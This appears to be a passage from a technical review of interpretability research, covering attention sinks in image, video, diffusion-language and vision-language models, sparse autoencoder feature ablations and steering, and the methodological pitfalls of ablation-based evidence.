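| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2% | 60.1% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6% | 59.5% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1% | 52.7% |
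| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7% | 61.0% |

The gate eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the broadcast sinks about fortyfold. Adding the global pathway and penalty to the gated model removed most of the new broadcast sinks. Fewer sinks did not mean better representations, since the model with the fewest sinks scored worst on all three tests and the one with the most had the best ImageNet score.

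Fesser and colleagues examined 368 heads per image (16 in each of 23 layers), so even 3.80 sinks amount to only about 1% of the heads. They counted a sink when at least 90% of the tokens gave half or more of their attention to the same token. When they required this of every token, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose clearly under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56.

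Each row of the table also represents a single training run. In the two models with the global pathway, the initial scaling factor on block outputs was 10,000 times larger than in the other two. The poor scores in the third row may therefore have causes other than the lack of sinks. In a separate experiment with three runs per design, gates and registers each improved segmentation scores. On ADE20K, the standard model scored 16.6%, and a model with both scored 20.0%. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

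The new sinks in the gated model may also not all be broadcasts. Fesser and colleagues classified them by the length of their value vectors, without accounting for the gate. A gated head can attend to a token with an ordinary value vector and still add nothing to the residual stream, because the gate can close afterward. Such a head would count as a broadcast in the table, even though it acts as a no-op.

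## Removing the most-attended tokens in image generators and vision-language models

Unlike the vision transformers discussed so far, which analyze an existing image in a single pass, a diffusion transformer makes a new image over many passes. It starts with image tokens of pure random noise. At each step, it processes the image tokens together with the tokens of a text prompt, estimates how to remove a little of the noise, and the result becomes the input for the next step. After about 20 to 50 steps, a decoder turns the image tokens into pixels. Every token can attend to every other, and the model revises the whole image at every step. The random seed determines the starting noise, so the same prompt and seed give the same image unless someone alters the model.

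### Blocking sinks in Stable Diffusion 3

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, used matched seeds to test whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs its attention sinks. For every head and step, they ranked the tokens by average attention received. Of the three layers they examined, layer 12 had the most concentrated attention, with about 9.5% on the top token, compared with less than 0.025% if attention were spread evenly over the more than 4,000 tokens. Nearly all the top tokens came from the text, but Wu and Summa did not identify which parts of the prompt they represent.

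They then subtracted 10,000 from the top tokens' attention scores before the softmax, which reduces their weights to practically zero and shifts the attention to other tokens. They did this for 553 prompts and compared each image with the unedited one from the same seed.

The table shows three measures. CLIP-T is the CLIP model's estimate of how well an image matches its prompt. HPS-v2 is another model's prediction of how much people would like the image. LPIPS measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images.

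| Tokens blocked in each head | Change in CLIP-T (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

Blocking the most-attended token in one layer lowered the match between text and image by 0.0005, which is within the 0.002 margin Wu and Summa had set for changes of no practical importance. Blocking five tokens lowered the preference score by a small but statistically clear amount.

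The images themselves changed considerably. In a separate test with 64 prompts, blocking the top token gave an LPIPS distance of 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 for a random token. Blocking five tokens gave 0.436 for the top tokens and 0.104 for random ones. The layout, viewpoint and style often changed, while the requested subject remained. This test blocked the same tokens in every head of layer 12, which is a stronger edit than the one in the table.

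The random control blocks the same number of tokens, but those tokens typically receive much less attention. Blocking the top token can redirect nearly a tenth of the attention, while blocking a typical token redirects almost none. The comparison therefore shows that sinks affect the image more than most tokens do, but it doesn't show that their effect is larger than their share of attention would suggest.

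### The prompt's meaning and the picture

These sinks contribute almost nothing to how well the image matches the prompt, as measured by CLIP, but they considerably affect the picture itself. Someone who wants any picture of a red bicycle can do without them, but they may be needed for editing a particular picture or making the frames of a video match.

Blocking the sinks seems to change what kind of image the model tends to make, beyond the differences a new seed produces, though a changed image is not necessarily a worse one. Wu and Summa measured this with FID, a distance between the overall statistics of two sets of images. A new seed gave an FID of 115 and a different sampling method gave 331, while blocking sinks gave between 432 and 996. They describe the effect as comparable to an aggressive change of sampling method, but even their mildest edit gave a higher FID than the sampling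 change they measured.

The margin of 0.002 is also open to question. Wu and Summa based it on the random variation in CLIP-T, so it reflects what their experiment could detect, not what would matter to a user. It is about 0.6% of a typical score, but we can't judge whether that is small without knowing how far CLIP-T falls when an image shows, for example, three apples instead of four.

The evidence is weaker when more tokens are blocked. On 64 prompts, blocking 50 sinks changed CLIP-T by −0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to +0.004. Because the interval includes zero, Wu and Summa conclude that the match with the prompt remains robust. But the interval also includes a loss of 0.008, four times their own margin, so the test was too small to support that conclusion. Blocking 50 sinks also lowered HPS-v2 by 0.020 more than blocking 50 random tokens did.

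Wu and Summa also replaced value vectors with zero or an average, and again found no clear change in CLIP-T. This test used only 32 prompts, and it seems to have edited the first token in the sequence, since the reduction in attention reported for these smaller tests matches a check on that token. The first token was the top sink in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

A better check on the main result used a model that answers questions about images. Across all 553 prompts, blocking the top token changed its score by 0.0001, with an interval of about ±0.004.

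Wu and Summa took their prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether objects have the right number, color and position, but they did not use its scoring. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports GenEval scores for FLUX.1, another diffusion transformer. Removing three common sink tokens throughout generation lowered the model's score from 67.14 to 64.81, but raised its score on a benchmark with longer prompts from 83.67 to 84.19. The small drop on GenEval suggests that removing sinks can cause errors in composition that a general measure such as CLIP-T might miss.

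Li, Yang and colleagues also edited the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention and averaged the effect over four scores. Blocking attention to the sinks lowered the average by 0.19% in FLUX.1 and 0.36% in Z-Image, a third diffusion transformer. Setting the sinks' values to zero lowered it by 0.71% and 0.58%. If a sink is a no-op, zeroing its value should do less harm than blocking attention to it. The model may therefore use the values of some of these sinks, although differences this small could be noise.

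Image generators that do not use diffusion can depend much more on a sink. Infinity-2B first produces a single token for the whole image, then adds increasingly fine grids of tokens. That first token is its main sink. Removing it from all later stages lowered the GenEval score from 64.56 to 11.37, while removing it from only the last few stages lowered the score to 63.35. But the first token is a very coarse version of the image, so the damage may come from losing its content.

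### Skipping heads in video models

Some video diffusion models have sinks that look like no-ops. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that Mochi has sinks only in its last four layers, including in over 80% of the heads in the last two. The sink tokens had much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Zeroing the output of every sink head, about 4% of all heads, left video quality intact, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads without sinks degraded it.

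This evidence consists of example videos, not scores. The random heads must also have come mostly from earlier layers, since few heads in the last two layers lacked sinks. Part of the contrast may therefore be due to differences between layers rather than to the sinks.

In Z-Image, removing 50 of the heads with the most concentrated attention lowered the average score by 2.36%, compared with 1.84% for 50 random heads, so the concentrated heads were not especially dispensable. Li, Yang and colleagues chose them by attention alone, which is also a poor guide to which heads are inactive in language models.

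Video generation does not require attention sinks. Wen and colleagues found none in the video models Wan and CogVideoX. They also retrained the last four layers of a version of Mochi from scratch, and its sinks disappeared.

However, designing a model without sinks does not necessarily improve its images. *TSGate* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators trained on captions with fixed section headings. The heading markers and separators became sinks, receiving over 20 times the average attention. Adding gates to the attention outputs suppressed the sinks and raised the score on free-form prompts from 55.5 to 59.0, but the score on prompts in the training format went from 78.6 to 78.3. With gates that also took the denoising step into account, the scores were 60.7 and 79.4, respectively. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this improvement to image tokens attending more to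 the prompt in the early steps.

### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with text made entirely of mask tokens. At each step, it predicts all the masked tokens and reveals those predicted with the highest confidence. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found that the sinks in such models often move as the text fills in. In Dream-7B, they typically start at the rightmost mask token and shift left. In LLaDA-8B, they tend to form on punctuation, white space and end markers, stay for several steps and then disappear. The sinks in MMaDA-8B mostly stay in place.

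Rulli and colleagues blocked the strongest sinks in every head and compared the results with those of Llama-3.1-8B, which generates text from left to right. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K math problems solved.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

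Removing one sink ruined Llama's performance, much as dropping the first tokens from memory does in other language models, but hardly affected the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model assigns lower confidence to the tokens disturbed by the edit and so reveals them later. They did not test this explanation.

The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. The experimenters used the attention at the previous step to choose which tokens to block, so they could miss a sink that had just moved. In Llama the sink stays in one place, so the edit reliably blocks it. They also ran no control with random tokens, so it is unclear whether the losses from blocking ten tokens are specific to sinks.

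Diffusion language models can still benefit from a reliable sink. *One Token Is Enough* reports that the moving sinks in these models have the smallest norm of any token, and that adding a sink token with a stable position consistently improved performance.

### Redirecting attention in vision-language models

To answer a question about an image, a vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn the image into tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *See What You Are Told* that some image tokens in models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B receive heavy attention whatever word the model is processing. When the word is "banana", for example, part of the attention goes to image patches unrelated to a banana.

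These sink tokens have very large activations in the same channels as the language model's start token. Kang and colleagues identified them by this property and then blocked the text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. This control is more demanding than the one for Stable Diffusion 3, because the random tokens received less attention and still mattered more. The sink tokens also contributed much shorter vectors to the text tokens than other image tokens did.

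Since the sink tokens seemed useless, Kang and colleagues took 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks such as the start token, and divided it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. If the sinks hold 0.5 of a head's attention and the non-sink image tokens hold 0.2, this moves 0.3 to those image tokens and makes each one's weight 2.5 times as large.

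They did this only in heads that gave at least 20% of their attention to the image, and most of that to tokens other than sinks. All six models they tested improved on every benchmark, without further training. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, which uses questions from blind people. The share of captions that mention absent objects fell from 45.0% to 43.2%.

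Redirecting attention in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to produce answers, and it scored zero on all three tests. The attention on sinks is therefore not always surplus. In a head that barely attends to the image, the procedure multiplies very small weights by a large factor, so the head may go from adding almost nothing to adding a large vector.

The improvements also do not show that sinks had been hurting the models' performance. Kang and colleagues did not try taking the same amount of attention from other tokens, so the benefit may come just from attending more to the image. Where the attention goes matters, because redirecting it only to text tokens lowered the score on a test for hallucinated objects from 85.9 to 70.3.

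### How visual sinks arise

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely ignores the vision encoder's high-norm tokens and forms its visual sinks on other tokens. The tokens that become sinks are already nearly identical across images when they enter the language model, which suggests that training has selected a small, consistent set.

The image usually comes before the question, and a language model's tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the question cannot influence which image tokens develop very large activations. This helps explain why the sinks stay in place when the question changes. Attention to the sinks can still vary between layers. In the model examined in *SAGE* (2026), attention in the early and final layers fell on nearly the same image regions for every prompt, while in the middle layers it varied with the prompt.

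*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations on image tokens in only ten of 25 vision-language models, requiring a value at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. Kang and colleagues had used a different criterion, which compares a token's largest value with the typical size of its other values. In 21 of the 25 models, that criterion selected at least 83% of all image tokens, so blocking the selected tokens would remove most of the image rather than a few sinks.

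In each of the ten models, one feed-forward block produces the visual spike when an image token's vector points closely enough in a particular direction. The same kind of mechanism produces spikes on text, usually in an earlier layer. The affected image tokens tend to be the ones least similar to the rest of the image. Visual spikes also depend on the sink in the text. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked attention from the future spike token to that sink, the visual spike did not form on at least 75% of images in nine of the ten models.

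Tiny changes to an image can create or remove a visual spike. In nine of the ten models, changing each color value by at most one step out of 255 was enough, and the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in at least 93% of attempts.

Ngnawé and colleagues also prevented spikes directly by removing the triggering direction from the feed-forward block's input. This eliminated the spikes in six models and made them less common in the other four. In eight of the ten models, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same. In the other two, the edit often changed the wording of image captions. Pixtral-12B gave the same caption for only 13% of images, compared with 63% when the researchers removed a random direction instead. Its new captions matched human-written captions more closely than its original ones did.

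## Strongly active features in sparse autoencoders

Some neurons in an image classifier respond strongly to one class of object, such as cats, and hardly at all to others. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed neurons to test whether this selectivity indicates that a neuron is important to the classifier. They found that neurons selective for one class were generally no more important than the rest.

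They measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on new images rose.

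In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In one that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Depth could explain part of this negative correlation, since neurons in later layers were more selective and removing them did less harm. But when Morcos and colleagues analyzed each layer separately, the relationship was still negative in the early layers, though it disappeared in the later ones. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others.

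Removing one neuron at a time can miss the importance of a group. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study that confirmed the result for single neurons but, when it removed several together, found signs that selectivity helps. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) removed more and more channels from a trained network, and removing the most selective ones first did less damage than removing channels in random order. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a test that penalized selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective neurons, and learning them sometimes made performance worse.

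Morcos and colleagues studied only selectivity for whole classes and warned that their result might not apply to narrower features. Researchers now look for such features mainly with sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation vector x, it computes

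z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first gives each feature j a strength z_j. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and allows none to be negative. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d_j (a column of W_dec) by its strength and adds up the results. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

SAEs differ in how they keep most strengths at zero. A standard ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, and its training penalizes the total strength of all features. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths for each token and needs no such penalty.

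To remove a feature, experimenters subtract z_j d_j from the model's activations. If d_j has length 1, the size of this edit equals the feature's strength, so removing a strongly active feature makes a large edit. The edit's effect on the model's output depends on what later layers do with the direction d_j.

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what those texts have in common. To find features related to a behavior, they often rank features by how closely each one's activity correlates with it. Both methods describe when a feature is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that the encoder reads from the residual stream and the decoder writes to it, so a description of when a feature is active covers only the reading.

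Liu and Deng showed that two edits of similar size at the same token can have very different effects. They used the model's weights to pick features whose direction clearly favors a few related words, such as "freezer" and "cold". They paired each with a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but favored no such group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the word-related feature changed the score of its associated word more than removing its match did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. This measure covers only one word, so it could miss effects the matched features had elsewhere.

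In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing a feature only at the image location where it was most active had almost no effect on an aircraft classifier. Removing it everywhere slightly weakened the evidence for the predicted aircraft, but none of the eight features tested changed the prediction when removed.

### A top-ranked feature with almost no effect

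*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a statistical method that scores features by how their activity relates to the answer's probability, selected 39 features for questions about national languages. The table shows how the probability of the right answer changed when the experimenters removed the feature ranked first or the one ranked 23rd.

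| Country in the prompt | Unedited | Without the 1st feature | Without the 23rd feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Lebanon | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.462 |
| Italy | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

On the Turkey prompt, removing the top-ranked feature changed the model's activations four times as much as removing the other feature, but barely affected the answer. Removing the 23rd feature made the answer, "Turkish", more likely.

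Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing their overall results, and their selection rule required features chosen by gradients to have a larger effect than those chosen by FDFI. The example therefore shows that the mismatch can happen, but not how common it is. None of these removals changed the model's most likely answer.

### Why observed activations cannot determine the effect of an edit

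Suppose that two activations, x_1 and x_2, are equal in every text anyone has observed, and that the model's output is x_2. Then x_1 predicts the output perfectly, yet adding 1 to x_1 alone does nothing. If the output were x_1 instead, all the observations would be the same, but the edit would raise the output by 1. In fact, for any number c, the formula

output = x_2 + c (x_1 − x_2)

fits every observation, because the term in brackets is always zero. Under this formula, adding 1 to x_1 changes the output by c. The observations are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

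Guo, Li and Chen prove a general version of this. They define the *attribution* of an edit as its average effect according to the slope of the output:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H stands for the activations, Δ(H) for the edit, and ∇F for the gradient of the output F. If the average edit moves the activations in a direction in which they do not vary across the observed texts, α cannot be determined from activations and outputs alone. In the tests, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the activations varied in at most ten directions out of thousands, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more directions, but an edit can still push activations in directions that natural text never does.

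The proof applies to someone who knows only the activations and outputs. A researcher who has the model can compute the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt.

Guo, Li and Chen compared gradients with linear probes on single-feature ablations in four language models. In 91% to 97% of cases, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer's probability would rise or fall. A linear probe, which estimates the effect from how the answer's probability varies with the feature's activity, was right in only 17% to 35%.

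Many of the probe's errors were predictions of no change, which count as wrong, so a rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the probe was worse than a coin toss. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, and many features are active only at earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt rarely predicted no change, but their sign still differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases.

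The early study of BERT's separator tokens drew a mistaken conclusion about large changes in attention from gradients. Guo, Li and Chen checked their gradients against real edits of different sizes. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they examined which method gave the top rank to the feature with the largest effect per unit of added strength.

| Size of the edit | Gradient | FDFI | Probe | Expected by chance |
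|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the feature's usual variation | 28 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| The feature's maximum observed strength | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 |

The gradient's advantage was large for moderate edits but almost disappeared at five times the maximum. Adding up the predictions for several features can also fail. On the Italy prompt, the gradients predicted that removing ten features together would make "Italian" more likely, but its probability fell from 0.622 to 0.593.

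The evidence for using gradients to choose features is also weaker than the evidence for using them to predict the effect of a given edit. Feature sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty interval for the average difference included zero.

### Firing frequency and the type of autoencoder

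In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) found that features active on many tokens were more likely to be causal in some types of SAE and less likely in others. They compared 20 SAEs of four types and counted a feature as causal if its strength times its gradient was large on average. The rank correlation between firing frequency and being causal was +0.74 in TopK SAEs, but ranged from −0.70 to −0.10 in the other three types (gated, p-anneal and standard ReLU).

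The negative correlations are striking because the measure favors frequent features, since a feature adds nothing to its average on texts where it is inactive. Sarkar and Deka attribute the TopK result to the selection rule, which links how often a feature is active to how strongly it activates.

They also compared SAEs of different sizes for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Going from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features multiplied the number of features that were ever meaningfully active by 15.6, but the number of causal ones by only 4.35. Most of the added features therefore seem to have little effect. But this result depends on the threshold for calling a feature causal. With a threshold ten times lower, the causal count grew by a factor of 21, faster than the number of active features. The scores also correlated only weakly (0.36) with the effects of setting features to zero.

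The choice of SAE also affects ablation results. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that are active for only one token (a word or word piece). Removing such a feature lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Two other families did not show this redundancy, even on the same model.

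A very small difference can determine whether a feature is active. A TopK SAE leaves a feature just below the cutoff inactive and gives one just above it a substantial strength. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined pairs of public TopK SAEs at different layers of a model. Setting one feature to zero in the earlier layer changed which features were active in the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A feature that switches on this way may look like a major change in the model even though the underlying activations have hardly changed.

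Conversely, a feature that is never active can have an effect when someone adds it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that matched a true direction were never active when that true feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 were never active in this way. Removing these features had no effect, but some of them could still steer the toy model effectively.

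### Features whose effects change with the context

A feature can affect a model's output in many texts without pushing it in the same direction each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *value-like* features, which relate to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from *pointer-like* features, which relate to an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

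They looked for pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B by choosing those that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. They then removed all the chosen features at the last token. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar firing frequency and average strength. The table shows accuracy for a TopK SAE on examples that the unedited model always got right.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without control features |
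|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence earlier | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label that goes with certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word, following examples | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

This is good evidence that firing patterns can help find important features. The control features were about as active, so general activity does not explain the difference. The chosen features differed from the controls in being active throughout one task. The effects were smaller with a standard ReLU SAE, where removing the five copying features lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

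Hoang and colleagues then removed single features in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always had the same kind of effect, these changes would point in one direction, but few features behaved this way. The effects of value-like features often varied along a small number of directions, and those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

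A feature that helps with copying should have scattered effects, because it would raise the score of whichever word is to be copied, such as "enlarged" in one prompt and another word in the next. Its effect on any one word, averaged over many prompts, would be close to zero even if the model could not copy without it. An average effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

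### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Researchers also use SAE features to steer a model, for instance by strengthening a feature to make the model write about a certain subject. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features that activate on a concept are often poor at making the model write about it. The paper distinguishes *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which mainly influence what it writes.

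For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction favors most when converted directly into output scores. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the *output score*, they greatly strengthened the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the best-ranked token on the list became:

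output score = P_after − P_before, where P = (1 − r/V) p

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responds to "primary", with an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, while strengthening it greatly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

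The "primary" feature helps the model predict "school" when the last word was "primary". It would be a poor choice for making the model write about primary things, because its function is to predict what comes next, not to repeat the concept.

Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, while those in the last third typically had high output scores. Few features scored high on both. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with an output score below 0.9, the average number of related tokens in the steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this gain came from favoring later layers, since using only those layers gave an average of about 0.8 without the filter.

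Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a separate test of steering, when they compare their filtered features with the scores published by the test's creators. Filtering helped less when they ran the unfiltered features themselves. It raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, or by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Asking the model in the prompt to mention the concept scored about 1.07 in both layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behavior is not the best way to steer.

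### Large ablation effects that come from cancellation

Ranking features by the effect of removing them can make unimportant features look essential. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs several times on the same activations with different random seeds. Their SAEs for GPT-2 had 3,072 features, of which at most 64 could be active at a token. For each SAE, they ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. For each feature, they then looked for one with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7) in another run.

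In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is unexpected, because features that the model depends on should be the most likely to reappear.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations. These values are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations, up to 99.9%. An SAE must reconstruct this direction accurately, but can do so in many ways.

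A simple case has two features. Let v be the main axis and u a direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The features' directions are

d_1 = 0.28 v + 0.96 u

d_2 = 0.28 v − 0.96 u

Suppose the activation is 56v. The SAE can reconstruct it exactly by giving both features a strength of 100, because the parts along u cancel.

| Features removed | Reconstruction | Length of the error | Part of the error off the main axis |
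|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56v | 0 | 0 |
| d_1 | 28v − 96u | 100 | 96 |
| d_2 | 28v + 96u | 100 | 96 |
| Both | 0 | 56 | 0 |

Removing one feature leaves a large vector along u, where the original activation had no component. Removing both loses the signal along v but adds nothing along u, so each feature looks more important by itself than the two do together. If the activation is av and each feature is at an angle θ from v, removing one feature causes an error of (a/2) tan θ along u, which grows without limit as θ approaches 90°.

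Another training run could use a different direction w, at right angles to both v and u, and reconstruct the same activation from 0.28v + 0.96w and 0.28v − 0.96w. Each of these features has a cosine of about 0.08 with each feature in the first pair, so they would not count as a match. A single feature along v would also work, and its strength would be 56, compared with a total of 200 for the pair. But a TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, not their strengths, so nothing in its training favors the simpler solution.

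To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan split each of the top 50 features into a part along the main axis and a part off it. In four of the models where the important features did not recur, removing only the off-axis part caused 88% to 100% of the damage, so losing the main axis does not explain the damage. The test alone does not prove cancellation, because the off-axis part also caused all of the damage in Gemma-2-2B, where most of the top features did recur.

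Removing the features together gives better evidence than removing them one at a time. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the off-axis parts one feature at a time raised the loss by a total of 5.07, and removing the parts along the axis raised it by 0.28. When Delisle and Tan removed the parts from all 50 features at once, the loss rose by 1.98 for the off-axis parts and by 4.43 for the parts along the axis. As in the two-feature example, removing the off-axis parts together did much less damage than the separate removals suggested. Joint removal also took out much of the massive activation, which many language models depend on.

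A penalty on the total strength of the features should favor solutions with less cancellation. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. The next table gives the same share for different types of SAE. JumpReLU SAEs set every strength below a learned threshold to zero.

| Model | Variation along the main axis | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with penalty |
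|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 32.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 97.0% |

Other measures of importance do not reliably avoid the problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by strength times gradient, only 12.5% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2 and none in Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing a feature's strength with its average gave 4% in GPT-2 and 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing each nonzero strength with another from the same feature on a different text gave 83% in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

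The massive activations also make SAEs look more accurate than they are. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation off the main axis.

Delisle and Tan propose training the SAE on activations without the main axis and adding the axis back to the reconstruction afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring top features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding features partly aligned with the axis from the ranking worked about as well. In GPT-2, this exclusion reduced the average effect of the top 50 features from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance of the original top 50 came from features that helped reconstruct the axis.

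The corrected ranking also helped to find features that control behavior in three of four models. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 in each ranking and edited them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the aligned features left out, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in 64% to 65% of cases with either ranking.

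## What counts as evidence that an internal pattern has a function

When an experimenter removes part of a model, the choice of what replaces it can determine the result. Setting the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their average made almost no difference. The same two interventions had the same effects when applied to the registers of vision transformers.

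### Four kinds of replacement

| Replacement | What a change in the output suggests | Unnatural states it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (zero ablation) | The model depends on something being there | Later layers may never have received a zero at that place |
| Average over many inputs (mean ablation) | The model depends on how the value varies | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Value from an unrelated input (resample ablation) | The model uses information specific to this input | The value is natural, but may not fit the rest of the run |
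| Value from a chosen, similar prompt (activation patching) | The model uses the property in which the two prompts differ | The same mismatch, usually milder |

An average activation can be unnatural. For example, if an activation is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its average is near 0, which represents neither.

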